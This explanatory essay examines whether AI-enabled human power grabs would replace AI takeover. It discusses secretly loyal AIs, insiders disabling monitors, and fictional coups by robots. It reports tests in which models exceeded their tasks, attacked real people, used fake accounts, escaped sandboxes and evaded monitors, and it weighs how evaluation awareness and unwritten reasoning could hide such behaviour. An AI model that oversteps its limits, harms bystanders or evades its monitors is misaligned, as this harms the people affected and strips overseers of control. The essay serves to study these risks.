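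Even with five AI companies instead of one, only five people would control AI if each company's AI obeyed only its chief executive.

### Company heads, heads of state and committees

The three dangers apply differently to the people who might end up in power:

| | Openly loyal AI | Secret loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Can impose it on the company's own AI workforce | Best placed to plant them | Usually first to use new models |
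| Head of state | Can claim authority over military and government AI | Possible, but harder without a developer's help | Can demand it for national security |
| Committee | AI obeys the committee's formal decisions | One member could capture the AI without the others knowing | Likely if projects merge under the committee |

A company head has no army, so he would have to subvert the state's weapons, secretly build new ones or gain power through politics. A head of state may already command the army and mainly needs to replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that either could use his formal authority to order AIs to make their successor AIs secretly loyal to him, which could let him keep power after losing his office.

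A government could also lose power to someone it appointed. In a short story in Forethought's report, the United States merges its leading AI projects in 2030 and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he secretly makes all future systems loyal to him, and the military deploys them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. No rival project is advanced enough to find the hidden loyalties beforehand.

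A committee is safer in one respect, because its members can watch one another, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending. But the committee as a whole could still take over. Forethought considers a proposal to have a committee settle what an AI's rules mean, much as courts interpret laws. If a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and legislature without any basis, the army would probably ignore it, but an AI trained to defer completely to its committee would go along with a similar claim.

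### How rivals could obstruct a seizure

Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely if there is only one leading project. One reason is that outsiders would lack the expertise to examine the project's AI for secret loyalties. The project could use its own AI systems to check, but those systems might have the same loyalties. A company with comparable technology could check independently.

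Governments could also buy from several suppliers and have AIs from different projects monitor one another. Someone who had subverted one company's drones would then face drones from other companies. This protection works only if the suppliers and the AIs are truly independent. If three weapons manufacturers all used the same developer's AI to design and run their drones, that developer could subvert all of them.

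Having several independent AI suppliers would restore some of the uncertainty that makes coups difficult. A plotter with one loyal AI would have to guess how the others would react. It would also be harder to convince the country that the coup had already succeeded if people could ask another company's AI. Competition for customers gives developers a reason to release their better models, which makes it harder for anyone to keep exclusive access to them.

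These checks also work against misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours notes that auditing an AI's goals makes it harder for both humans and AIs to tamper with them. An AI that could expose a rival AI's secret loyalty to its chief executive might also expose that rival's own plan to take over. If rivals do act as a check, we should expect fewer seizures of power by both humans and AIs, which gives little support to the claim that human power grabs would replace AI takeover.

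### How a short lead could become a large one

The main weakness of this defence is that rivals may not stay comparable in ability. Suppose two companies advance at the same ordinary pace until their AI can do most of the research, and *s* times as fast after that. By the time the second company reaches this point, *L* months after the first, the leader is *sL* months' worth of ordinary progress beyond it. The gap in ability, measured in months of ordinary progress, has grown from *L* to *sL*.

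An appendix to AI 2027 gives one value for *s*. At one stage in the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs make algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. Overall progress is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, which they round to about five.

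Forethought cites a more dramatic possibility. Tom Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. That is 36 months of progress in four, or an average speed-up of nine. The table shows how large the gap becomes at each speed:

| Leader's head start | Gap at the ordinary pace | Gap at 5.5 times the pace | Gap at 9 times the pace |
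|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month of progress | 5.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 22 months | 36 months |

In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing superhuman AIs, the leader's two American rivals are one month behind. Even with AI progress at nine times its ordinary pace, that lag would equal less than a year of ordinary progress. A four-month lag could equal three years, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

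The follower will still reach the leader's present abilities in only four months, though, so the leader has to use its advantage quickly or prolong it. A cyberattack might fit into that period, while a plan to sell secretly loyal robots to the army might take too long. Forethought suggests that a leader could prolong its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their training runs. A sufficiently advanced leader might even make its rivals' AIs secretly loyal to itself, in which case having several companies would no longer offer any protection.

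The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and later gets the same speed-up. Published research or a stolen model would narrow the gap. The gap would widen if AI kept making research faster, but a shortage of computing power could prevent that. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback loop may be weak, leaving no developer with a lasting lead. The gap also may not matter for every task, since a somewhat weaker AI might still be good enough to find a hidden loyalty in a rival's AI.

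The same calculation applies to the gap between a company's executives and its customers. Forethought notes that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, a delay of about three months. If progress were 5.5 times as fast, the same delay would leave customers behind the executives by 16.5 months of progress at the original pace. A second company with the same delay would narrow the public's gap only if competition pushed both companies to release sooner.

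### Mergers, bargains and insiders

A government might merge rival AI developers into one project even if the race between them stayed close. Forethought gives two likely motives: keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and hostile states, and pooling the country's computing power. A merged project could also take more time over safety and guard its models better against theft. But it might have a lead of many years, and it would have no domestic competitors to inspect its work.

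Forethought therefore recommends against merging projects unless necessary to reduce other dangers. If a government merges them anyway, Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. It also favours having several organisations sell access to the AI, and having courts, legislators and ideally allied countries oversee it. This would preserve some outside checks, but it would not replace a rival that could build its own AI.

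Rivals might also make a deal and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one that enforces the deal, as in AI 2027. This might prevent a war, but it protects only the parties to the deal. Two misaligned AIs could divide the world this way, and so could two dictators with obedient AIs.

Each additional company also has its own executives who might try to seize power. If every company is equally likely to produce an attempt, and attempts are rare, five companies will produce about five times as many attempts as one. Competition then lowers the overall danger only if it makes each attempt less than a fifth as likely to succeed. Forethought's view that a single project is riskier implies that rivals obstruct one another enough to more than offset the extra attempts. That seems plausible while the companies have similar AI capabilities and supply the government separately, but much less so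 if one pulls far ahead.

### Concentration without a seizure

Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, thinks power grabs are only part of the problem. She and Davidson, her colleague at Forethought, agree that wealth and public understanding also matter, but she gives them more weight than he does. She thinks the danger is greatest when these problems combine. For example, wealth can buy political influence, and a confused public is less able to resist a power grab.

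She describes a future United States that still holds elections. Political parties choose their candidates with the help of AI that favours the companies running it. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising better handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This could happen without a coup, and the oligarchs could come from several competing companies. Competition among them might lower prices or improve the handouts, but it would not give citizens back the power to withhold their labour.

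Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or diamonds to neglect their people. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, which would be encouraging for other democracies, or because oil provides a smaller share of its revenue. The second explanation is more worrying, since Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

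Hadshar thinks manual work could become more valuable for a while if AI automates office work first, which would give workers a chance to strengthen institutions before they lose their leverage. She also expects governments to redistribute some of the new wealth, but she worries that people who live on handouts have little recourse if the government changes its mind.

Even the oligarchs in Hadshar's story could lose control through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight, but competition pushes each organisation to rely on AI instead. As people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to defend their influence in others. More developers could make this worse by adding to the competition that drives it.

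The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more concerned with the present. It argues that a few large companies already have too much power because they control data, computing power and investment. This concern does not depend on superintelligence or a planned coup.

These structural arguments make the likelihood of power grabs less important, but power grabs still matter. A contributor to the forum discussion *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* points out that one person would have difficulty ending up in charge without a power grab, while economic change alone seems more likely to leave power with a group. The contributor adds that the best time to prevent a power grab may still be early, when it looks like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

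### Doubts about persuasion and the danger of fear

Several of these routes depend on AI influencing what people believe, and it is unclear how well that would work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people's defences may already be good and that AI may not be much more persuasive than humans. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, cites a study by Hugo Mercier and others which found that most people still get their news from established sources and are harder to mislead than one might expect. Qureshi also doubts that people would trust what a company's AI tells them about that company.

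More recent evidence makes it less likely that there is a low limit on how persuasive AI can become. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading a country to accept a dictator.

Hadshar accepts that AI might improve public understanding overall. She worries more about the gap between the best private AI and what everyone else can use, and about smaller groups whose judgement is especially important, such as journalists and Supreme Court justices. These people may have to rely on AI to keep up with events, and a slight bias in what it shows them would be hard to notice.

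In the race ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI wins through ordinary lobbying and office politics. They say the plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist, so it does not require a superintelligence that could talk anyone into anything. Doubts about mass manipulation therefore weaken Hadshar's story more than theirs, and have little bearing on a coup by robots that already obey one person.

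80,000 Hours worries that warnings about power grabs might "trigger a scramble for power", in which people try to seize control because they expect someone else to do so first. Adding developers could make this worse by giving each of them more rivals to fear. Some safeguards only shift the danger. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies would hinder an executive trying to seize power but might help an official do so.

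Hadshar observes that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, yet AI companies are racing to build the most capable systems first and the United States is seeking dominance in AI. Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to strong protections while they are still unsure who would win, because any of them could lose. That reasoning works best when several developers are close in capability. If one developer gains a clear lead, its leader has less reason to accept limits, and the others have more reason to act while they still can.

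## Whether human control presupposes that alignment is solved, and what tests of AI models show

A few people can seize power through AI only if the AI does what they want. The most serious objection to the replacement claim starts from this condition. The argument for AI takeover assumes that developers will fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intended. A story in which a committee or an executive rules through a superintelligence drops that assumption, which is why humans end up in charge. The additional developers don't explain the change, because having more companies does not by itself make anyone's AI obey.

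Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold the strongest form of this view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow modern AIs through training rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can choose what goals the AIs end up with. They expect a superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone, including its builders. On their view, a would-be dictator who won the race to build one would lose control of it too.

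A reader of Kastner's story about a company head who quietly takes over asks whether it would be easier to make an AI serve one person's preferences than a complicated ideal such as liberal democracy. The reply on the AI Futures Project's site says that serving a single person probably already involves the hard part of the problem, and "we don't know how to do that". If so, a dictator would face much the same technical obstacle as a company that wanted to benefit humanity.

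The objection is about superintelligence, but a coup might need a much less capable AI. An AI that could hack well, fly drones and follow orders for a few weeks might be enough to put someone in power, even if the methods that made it obey would fail on a stronger system. The new ruler might then build that stronger system and lose power to it. In that case, a human power grab would come before AI takeover without replacing it.

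### A ruler served by AI and a ruler used by it

Kastner concedes a tension between solved alignment and goals that nobody can check, but that tension depends on why the checks fail. In the AI Futures Project's account, they could fail for technical or institutional reasons. If the AIs recognise tests or sabotage them, developers would have little basis for believing that they had solved alignment. If good tests exist but nobody runs them, a company could have a reliable way of training its AI and still miss a secret loyalty, because the person who planted it also had the authority to switch off the monitors.

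Kastner also concedes that an executive who seizes power with a loyal AI looks "basically identical from the outside" to one whom a misaligned AI is using and will later discard. Both get excellent advice and see their rivals fail. This concession is a bigger problem for a would-be ruler than the first, because the executive can't inspect the AI's goals either and would need to be unreasonably confident of its loyalty before acting.

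Kastner hopes that this will deter people. It would probably deter the careful ones, so those who went ahead would tend to be people who overestimated their AI's loyalty. Some attempts at a human power grab would then turn into AI takeovers. An observer might also be unable to tell which had happened until long after the executive appeared to take power.

### The case for expecting alignment to succeed

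People who expect alignment to succeed reply that its failure is also an assumption, and that developers can gather evidence about it as they go. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such evidence to assess the company's own models. It concludes that they are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious, unnoticed fault that affects a model's behaviour generally.

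Anthropic considers such a fault unlikely based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its assessment of the current ones. It considers the fault "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experience with adversarially designed training or its analysis of the training these models received. Its stronger conclusion comes from combining these four lines of evidence, which works best if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could undermine at least two of them, the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones. Anthropic lists test awareness among the limits of its argument, along with the possibility that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

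The report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, which would seem to include a loyalty planted by an insider. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's wider argument about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. An outside review on those terms can find weak reasoning, but it would have trouble detecting a loyalty that an executive had planted in secret.

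Another reply is that alignment may succeed at some companies and fail at others, as it does in Veld's scenario. The number of developers would then matter, but how much would depend on whether the companies' mistakes were independent. With three companies that each have an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5% if their results are independent, but only 50% if they use the same methods and all succeed or fail together. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely would put the chance at ½ × 87.5% + ½ × 50%, or about 69%.

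Recent failures look fairly similar across companies. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, introduced its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it cited incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In each case, an AI asked only to complete a cybersecurity test went on to do things that nobody had approved.

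### How well present models obey

The best-documented of these incidents happened in AISI's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code.

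AISI then rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, with its hacking safeguards off, and found that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's two previous models.

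Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault amounts to a plan to take over the world. The second might appeal to someone trying to seize power, who would want an AI that completed its task even if bystanders were harmed. But that person would also need the AI to keep to the plan, and Mythos 5 repeatedly exceeded the limits of its task.

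Newer models do better on some tests. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It is reportedly less likely to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI can reach (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and watched whether models used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security (November 2026).

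That is a large improvement in a few months, but a ruler who depended on AI would need far more reliability. If an AI broke the rules in 3.1% of such situations, independently each time, the chance of at least one breach in a hundred situations would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. The scenarios are meant to tempt the model, so ordinary work would produce fewer breaches. But a far more capable AI with its own goals might obey thousands of times and disobey only when it could win, and a low average rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence against that possibility.

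Anthropic rates the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees but complains that such ratings are still "a function of vibes". He means that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, without saying beforehand what result would change its mind.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 Anthropic study, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour carries over from training to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' misbehaviour to about zero on one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the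 test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

The study gives reason to hope that an AI can be taught values that hold up in unfamiliar circumstances. It also shows how training on the test could fool a developer. But researchers invented the circumstances it tested, for models much weaker than a superintelligence. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less hopeful in December. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

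### Models that suspect a test

The improvement in newer models may come from better goals or from a better ability to notice tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which is responsible.

In 96% of runs in one AISI test before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on AISI's work by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would otherwise, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the results are worthless.

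Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Opus 5 in 32%.

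cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly says in which direction, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's choices. The direction matters a great deal. A model might behave better because it wants to pass, in which case tests make it look safer than it is. Or it might behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

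Developers also monitor their AIs at work, usually by having one AI review another's actions and written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how such checks might weaken. By December, AISI had results from tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AIs are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

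One of those properties is that an AI has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that would take such a student about six minutes. An AI that can reason this much without writing anything down could also do some plotting that way. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

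AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. If it made an attempt in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

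These results come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and they measure ability, because AISI told the models to escape. Anthropic's figure of 3.1% measures inclination. AISI's results are still directly relevant to Kastner's assumption that nobody will catch an AI with the wrong loyalties. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

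Developers could read an AI's goals from its internal workings instead of relying on its unreliable behaviour and incomplete reasoning. But the teams working on such methods have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's group moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Anthropic's group announced a similar change in December 2026.

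Lindsey says one reason for the change is that models' reasoning is becoming less readable, which makes tools for examining their internals more urgent. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The monitors might improve quickly, but an AI much more capable than its overseers might be able to hide from these tools in ways that no present model can.

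Tests of 2025 and 2026 models therefore support Kastner's assumption about checking better than the assumption about alignment. The two assumptions are linked, because the harder it is to check an AI, the less its good behaviour proves. Auditors might miss an AI's secret loyalty to someone planning to rule through it, but that person could just as easily miss a goal the AI had acquired by accident.

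### What company rules forbid

Even if alignment succeeds, an AI might not obey a usurper, because its developers might have intended it to refuse. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and why, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic. It notes that people who seize power this way have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands".

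The constitution asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people are gaining it through a fair process, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It absolutely bans Claude from helping with the most flagrant attempts to seize extreme societal, military or economic control. Claude may refuse to take part, but Anthropic does not want it to fight back through deception or sabotage. An AI that resisted people whenever it judged their power illegitimate would be dangerous if its judgement were wrong.

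OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, addresses the issue mainly by prohibiting certain uses. Its 2025 text rules out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. OpenAI's top-level rules take priority over instructions from businesses and users, which should stop customers from overriding the prohibitions. However, OpenAI still controls the rules.

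The sandbox and hacking tests do not show whether models would follow these rules. A realistic test would be hard to design, because the AI might receive a plot as hundreds of ordinary-looking tasks, none of which mentioned a coup. Orders might also come from someone with real authority, during an emergency in which the law was unclear. The AISI incident is a bad sign, because a model that reasons its way into believing that its victims are simulated might also reason its way into believing that a seizure of power is legitimate. And if a model recognised a staged coup as a test, its refusal would be weak evidence of how it would act in a real one. Researchers are studying how hidden loyalties might get into AI models and whether anyone could find them.

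The rules also apply only to the models that a company trains to follow them. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access Claude models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In Kastner's scenario, the company head starts with an internal AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that every sufficiently powerful AI should have to follow the company's published rules, including AIs that only staff can use. It also warns that a company could keep its full rules internal and publish a summary that leaves out how they resolve conflicts in the chief executive's favour.

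Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop insiders from planting loyalties, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Monitoring that even the chief executive could not switch off would do much to prevent this, but a company could not learn how to give a superintelligence the right goals by supervising its staff, however closely. If Kastner is right, a world that solved alignment would also have good means of preventing a human power grab, provided that somebody outside the company insisted on using them.

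## Real disputes over who controls frontier AI

During 2026 the US government increasingly claimed a say in how AI companies used, sold and studied their models. The companies sometimes complied and sometimes sued. In the scenarios, governments merge companies, executives act on their own authority, and rivals occasionally restrain one another. The real disputes give some idea of which of these has started to happen. None of the disputes was an attempt to seize power. The AI involved was far weaker than the scenarios' superintelligence, so the disputes are better evidence about how such scenarios might begin than about how they would end.

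### A field without a clear leader

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. In reality, at least three American companies were near the front in late 2026. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index for November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a score of 65 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, which suggests that Meta trails them, although this score does not cover a more capable version of the model.

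The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, according to a congressional report covered by The Record (November 2026). This gap could grow, because a US rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

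Public rankings leave out unreleased models. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing such models. The similar discoveries suggest that neither company is far ahead. But the companies are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether one was weeks or months behind the other.

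This looks more like Veld's scenario, in which two American companies are a month behind the leader, than like AI 2027. It also fits Harms's prediction that several American companies would stay close together. It is weaker evidence of what would happen once AI does most AI research, when a short lead could turn into a large one.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders worried about human power grabs years before today's frontier models existed. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new corporate structure, cofounder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman, also on behalf of Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create such a dictatorship.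 Sutskever shared the fear, but objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator too. He also questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive.

OpenAI's founders had seen a second developer as protection against Google, but then found they did not trust one another to run it. Musk later started a competitor, xAI, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. Disputes over control and direction have therefore tended to increase the number of developers, though each new company has another chief executive who might want too much power.

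The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and accused Altman and his deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

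The verdict left open whether OpenAI had stayed true to its founding purpose. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation formally controls the business, but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise "with a charitable shareholder". It also concludes that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk had an unusually strong motive and ample money, and still did not get a ruling on the main question. The lawsuit served as a check on a rival mainly by making public what the founders had said about one another in private.

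### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most open conflict between a company and the state began over two restrictions in Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

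On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department soon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

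Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic fought the designations in two courts, which disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and considered it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

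Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The government used its position as a customer to punish Anthropic and did not try to take the company over or merge it with another. Having another supplier probably made that easier. If Anthropic had been the only company with a suitable model, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or find a way to compel it. Competition therefore gave the government less reason to consolidate the industry, but it also limited what Anthropic's refusal could achieve. A company can keep its own AI out of a particular use, but the military can still get AI for that use unless other suppliers insist on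 similar terms.

This complicates Forethought's advice that governments buy AI from several independent developers, because the developers can compete by imposing fewer conditions, and a government can drop any that object.

The appeals court worried that a military AI might refuse an order. That capacity to refuse is a hazard to a commander with a lawful mission, but it would also obstruct a commander attempting a coup. Anthropic's restrictions were narrower than a general right to refuse, and the company defended one of them on the practical ground that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Still, the case shows that a government may treat such restrictions as a security risk long before anyone tries to misuse the army.

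So far the courts have done more than rival companies to restrain the government. The market has also limited the damage to Anthropic. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

### Access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged the model's ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much the model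 improved the discovery of flaws in practice.

The decision started an online discussion about what Mythos implied for AI-enabled coups. One contributor argued that Mythos reduced the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a decisive moment. They also thought it made one route to a coup that Forethought had described, hacking an army's autonomous weapons, look like a much nearer danger. Someone replied that such a coup would need strictly weaker technology than superintelligence.

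This nearer danger may still be some way off, because the hacking route works only against an army that relies heavily on autonomous weapons, and because disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it afterwards.

The contributor was equally concerned that a private company had chosen Glasswing's members without any agreed public criteria, and so had decided which institutions could protect themselves against a potentially state-level threat. The contributor thought Anthropic had behaved responsibly and that giving defenders a head start was a useful precedent. But if access to one company's model becomes this valuable, people planning to seize power have a reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

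Competitors soon weakened Anthropic's exclusive position. In September, about five months after the Mythos decision, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first. Organisations that Anthropic turned away can now apply to OpenAI, but a second supplier does not give the public a say, and two companies with similar rules may exclude much the same people.

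By then the government had shown that it could overrule such decisions. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented extension of export controls. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

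The government apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the demonstration revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

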